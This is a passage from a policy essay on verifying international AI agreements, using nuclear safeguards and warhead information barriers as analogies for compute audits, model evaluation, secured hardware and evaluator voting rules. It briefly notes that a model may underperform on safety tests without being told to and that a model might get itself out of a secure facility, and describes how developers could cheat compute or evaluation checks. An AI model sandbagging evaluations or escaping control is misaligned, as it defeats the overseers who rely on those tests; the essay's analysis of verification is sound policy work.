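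The two sides settled the dispute at the end of that year. Brazil could cover the bearings in the first section of the plant but had to redesign the casings for later sections (Squassoni and Fite, *Brazil as Litmus Test*). In return, the IAEA got extra monitoring where uranium gas enters and leaves the centrifuges. The agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, said this would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets (Arms Control Association, *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*, 2005).

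Inspectors can learn a lot at those points because the amounts have to add up. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 7.11 kg of uranium-235, the type needed for bombs. It produces 123 kg of reactor-grade uranium at 4 per cent uranium-235 and 877 kg of waste at 0.25 per cent. The product then contains 4.92 kg of uranium-235 and the waste contains 2.19 kg, which add up to the original 7.11 kg. If half a kilogram were missing, inspectors would know without seeing a centrifuge. They would still want to check the pipes, in case uranium was entering or leaving somewhere they were not measuring.

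The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* suggests that Brazil may have used the panels to hide where its centrifuge technology came from, not just to hide the bearings. An inspector who agrees not to look at something cannot tell whether the state is protecting a trade secret or concealing something embarrassing.

ABACC had accepted Brazil's proposed procedures while the IAEA was still asking for more, according to a Brazilian government statement published by EBC (2004). Perhaps ABACC's inspectors knew enough about the plant to need less access. They may also have been too accommodating, since Argentina had enrichment secrets of its own to protect.

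### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Past treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count. A treaty to dismantle warheads would need inspectors to confirm that each object was a real warhead. Measuring the object's radiation could confirm this, but would also reveal the warhead's design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to solve this problem with *information barriers*, devices that take the sensitive measurement and show the inspector only whether the object passed.

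In a nuclear warhead inspection, both sides have to trust the same measuring device. The host worries that it will leak the warhead's design, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch will let a fake pass. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reported that almost 30 years of work had produced no widely accepted system. They built theirs around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has only about 4,200 transistors, and its makers would not have thought to sabotage it for a future warhead inspection.

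*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for inspecting warheads that uses no computer. It fires pulses of neutrons through an object. Slower neutrons arrive later, and each type of uranium absorbs neutrons of particular speeds, so the arrival times reveal what the object contains. A circuit of about 500 simple parts counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed periods and discards the rest before anyone can record them. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness also sits in the beam so inspectors can't work backwards from the counts to the design.

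In a test with uranium plates, the barrier distinguished highly enriched uranium, standing in for a real warhead, from depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. Only 15 of its parts carry the sensitive signal, and inspectors could X-ray them or take them apart. But somebody could still substitute a doctored part, and Kowitt and colleagues did not work out how to certify the neutron source, the detector or the cables. The barrier greatly reduces what the two sides have to trust each other about, but they still need some trust that the equipment itself is sound.

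These devices compare an object with a reference, such as a warhead that inspectors have picked at random from a deployed missile. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, showed that a detector without electronics could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The same idea could help confirm that a company has released the AI model it submitted for testing. It can't show that the model is safe, because that would require an advanced reference model that both governments already know is safe, and nobody has one.

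### Measuring compute and judging safety

Some AI rules require only the kind of measurement that nuclear inspectors make. To check a compute cap, inspectors could have data centres record what their chips do, then work out whether enough chip time is left over for a forbidden training run. The accounting is difficult because developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP may actually use 1.5 × 10²⁵, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out. A developer could also falsely claim to have repeated calculations and secretly use the spare capacity.

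Inspectors could check the records by rerunning a random sample of the jobs. If 1 per cent of the recorded jobs are false, a sample of 50 has about a 40 per cent chance of including one, and a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. But inspectors need a job's code to rerun it, so even checking a compute cap this way can expose a developer's methods. Inspectors could count chips or slow the connections between them without seeing any code.

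Experts cannot settle whether a model is safe with a similar calculation. American and Chinese experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the remaining risk was acceptable. They would also need several kinds of evidence, some much more revealing than others.

| What an evaluator might see | What it helps to show | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to tests | What the model can and will do when asked | Little about training, though a rival could train its own model on the answers |
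| The inside of the model, with permission to retrain it | Abilities or intentions that ordinary questions miss | The model's design, and the whole model if someone copies it |
| Training records | Whether the developer used the data and compute it declared | Much of the training recipe |
| Unpublished methods | Whether safety evidence from older models still applies | The algorithmic secrets themselves |
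| Security arrangements | Whether a thief, or the model itself, could get the model out | Weak points for an attacker, but few algorithms |

A treaty that relied on test answers and security checks could leave most algorithms secret. Amodei's embedded evaluators might see everything in the table, and Plan A would publish the methods.

Evaluators also have secrets, so American officials who test a Chinese model may give away as much as they learn. A good evaluator knows how to get the best performance out of a model, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer could use the same techniques to improve its products. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers, and some developers now build it into the model's instructions. Tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons may also contain knowledge that a government would not want a rival to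 see.

### One model, four arrangements

Suppose the American developer with the unpublished training method finishes a new model. A treaty bans the release of any model that could give a novice serious help in making a pathogen, and China wants evidence that this one complies.

**National evaluators with common tests.** American officials run an agreed test on an American model and send Beijing the score. The developer's methods stay in the United States, and only the American government can block the release. The two governments could begin almost at once, because common procedures mostly consist of what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared procedures and joint research on verification less risky for rivals than joint testing.

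China has to believe the score. Once the model was on sale, Chinese evaluators could repeat the test as ordinary customers, and a very different result would suggest that somebody had lied. But they would find out only after the release, and they couldn't test a model that the company used only internally. The public version might also refuse questions that the underlying model could answer.

**Paired inspectors.** An American and a Chinese inspector run the test together at the developer's office, and both must sign off on the model. The Chinese inspector can watch the answers appear, follow up on an odd one and insist on another run. This needs no new technology. American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024, though allies have less to fear from each other.

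The Chinese inspector would learn far more than the model's test score and could take some of that knowledge home. ABACC's inspectors go back to their jobs in the nuclear industry after an inspection. The AI equivalent would be a DeepSeek engineer who inspected OpenAI in March and returned to DeepSeek in April. Inspectors could live on site and have little contact with home, but they would eventually leave. The Chinese inspector also could not be sure she was testing the right model, since the developer might show her a weaker one.

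A neutral body staffed by people from other countries could test the model in a data centre that both governments trust, and tell Beijing only whether it passed. The body would be able to block the release, so whoever controlled it would have that power too. If it handled models from many developers, a single spy or break-in could expose all of them.

Neutral staff, like the IAEA's, may also lack detailed knowledge of what they inspect. A neutral AI body would have to compete for staff with the companies it evaluated. It would also need a data centre that both rival states trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such facilities "a tall order" and says that work on them needs to start early.

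**Secured hardware** runs the test inside a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

1. Both governments examine and approve the test program.
2. The developer supplies the model and the evaluators supply the questions, all encrypted.
3. The hardware runs only the approved program and releases only the agreed result, such as pass or fail.
4. It also releases a signed *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model. Inspectors can later check that the model on sale has the same fingerprint.

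China would learn that the model had passed and that the company had released that same model, but not how it was trained. The developer would not see the test questions. Either government could refuse to approve the program beforehand, but neither could block the result once the test began.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools of this kind could make rules on AI credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets. The hardware may not yet be secure enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* described simple tests of this kind as nearly solved in theory, but estimated that proving the same model had gone through training, testing and release was one to four years away. That estimate dates from late 2024, when the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 worked on only one chip at a time and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced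 physical attacks. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concluded that governments could not confidently verify rules on large-scale AI without significant further research.

The governments would face the same trust problem as they do with warheads. An American company designs the chip, so Beijing would have to worry that it contains a hidden switch that turns an American model's fail into a pass, or that it will send a copy of a Chinese model to Washington. A frontier model can't run on a computer as simple as an Apple IIe, and modern AI chips have billions of transistors too small for inspectors to check with X-rays.

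Engineers might get around this by adding a simpler secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. One version might take less than two years to design and test, and would fit existing chips. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals develop such tools in the open and pay people to find flaws, because either side might try to build in a back door.

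Secured hardware also works best for a fixed list of questions. An evaluator who saw a strange answer might want to retrain the model or look inside it, and both governments would have to approve the code for each new experiment. The governments could instead build an AI evaluator together, let it examine the model freely and have it report only its conclusion. But they would then have to agree that this AI was trustworthy, which is much the same problem they faced with the developer's model.

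### What a pass would prove

A perfectly secure test can still miss a danger. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every 10,000 conversations about biology. Evaluators who try 5,000 such conversations have a 61 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If users have a million of these conversations a day, the model will give dangerous help in about 100 of them.

The developer may also have trained the model to do badly on the test, or the model may do so without being told to. Even if neither happens, a test can understate a model's abilities, because somebody may later find a better way to use it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out the full abilities of a sufficiently advanced AI.

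Governments would have other sources of evidence. Whistleblowers might report a rigged test, and spies might notice a company using a much stronger model than the one it had submitted. A model that ran factories or managed an army's supplies would be hard to hide, but one that did AI research or broke into computers might leave few signs.

Carlsmith supposes that a safety case might require a great deal of secret information, and this becomes more plausible as models improve. A developer can show that a weak model is safe by showing that it fails at dangerous tasks. Once a model can do those tasks, the developer has to show that it won't, and the evidence may depend on how the developer trained it. The tests that best protect secrets may therefore be adequate only for weak models, which worry governments least. A treaty could allow for this by capping capability at a lower level, so that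 even a crude test left a margin for error, but this would also ban some safe models.

### Who can say no

Even if the tests worked and leaked nothing, someone would have the power to refuse approval. American and Chinese companies could remain separate but all depend on the same evaluator. Several rules could limit that power.

Published standards would make it harder to reject a model for political reasons, because the developer could point to the standard it had met. But developers would train their models to pass any test they could read in advance. Bucknall and colleagues add that a precise measure of a dangerous ability can guide someone trying to create it. Evaluators could publish the passing score and the marking method but keep the questions secret.

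A deadline would stop an evaluator from blocking a model by never finishing, but the treaty would have to say what happened if the evaluator missed it. If the model were then approved automatically, a developer could submit a safety case too long to review in time. If it were refused, the evaluator could block it by missing the deadline. Late cases could instead go automatically to a second evaluator, although more people would then see the developer's secrets.

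Appeals involve a similar trade-off. A panel that reconsidered whether a model was safe would need all the evidence the first evaluator had. One that checked only whether the evaluator had followed the rules would need much less, but it couldn't correct an honest mistake about the danger.

If there are several independent evaluators, none of them needs a veto. Suppose there are three, and each approves 90 per cent of safe models and mistakenly approves 20 per cent of dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, the voting rule greatly affects how many safe and dangerous models are approved.

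| Rule | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 90% | 20% |
| Two of three must approve | 97% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 73% | 1% |

Majority voting approves more safe models and fewer dangerous ones than a single evaluator does. It is also less vulnerable than a unanimity rule to an evaluator who acts in bad faith. If one of the three took orders from a government and rejected everything, a unanimity rule would block every model. Under majority voting, the other two would still approve 81 per cent of safe models and only 4 per cent of dangerous ones.

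Real evaluators would make some of the same mistakes, particularly if they used the same tests, so the true benefit would be smaller. Adding evaluators also adds people who might leak. If each of three evaluators had a 10 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one did would be 27 per cent. Secured hardware would help because several evaluators could run their own tests without seeing the model.

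If the United States, China and a third country each chose an evaluator, the third country's would often have the deciding vote when the two rivals disagreed. Countries such as Brazil or India would then have more influence than under the MIRI draft or Plan A. Washington and Beijing might refuse because either could be outvoted on its own company's model. They might more easily accept majority voting on whether a developer had met a published standard, while keeping the power to set that standard themselves.
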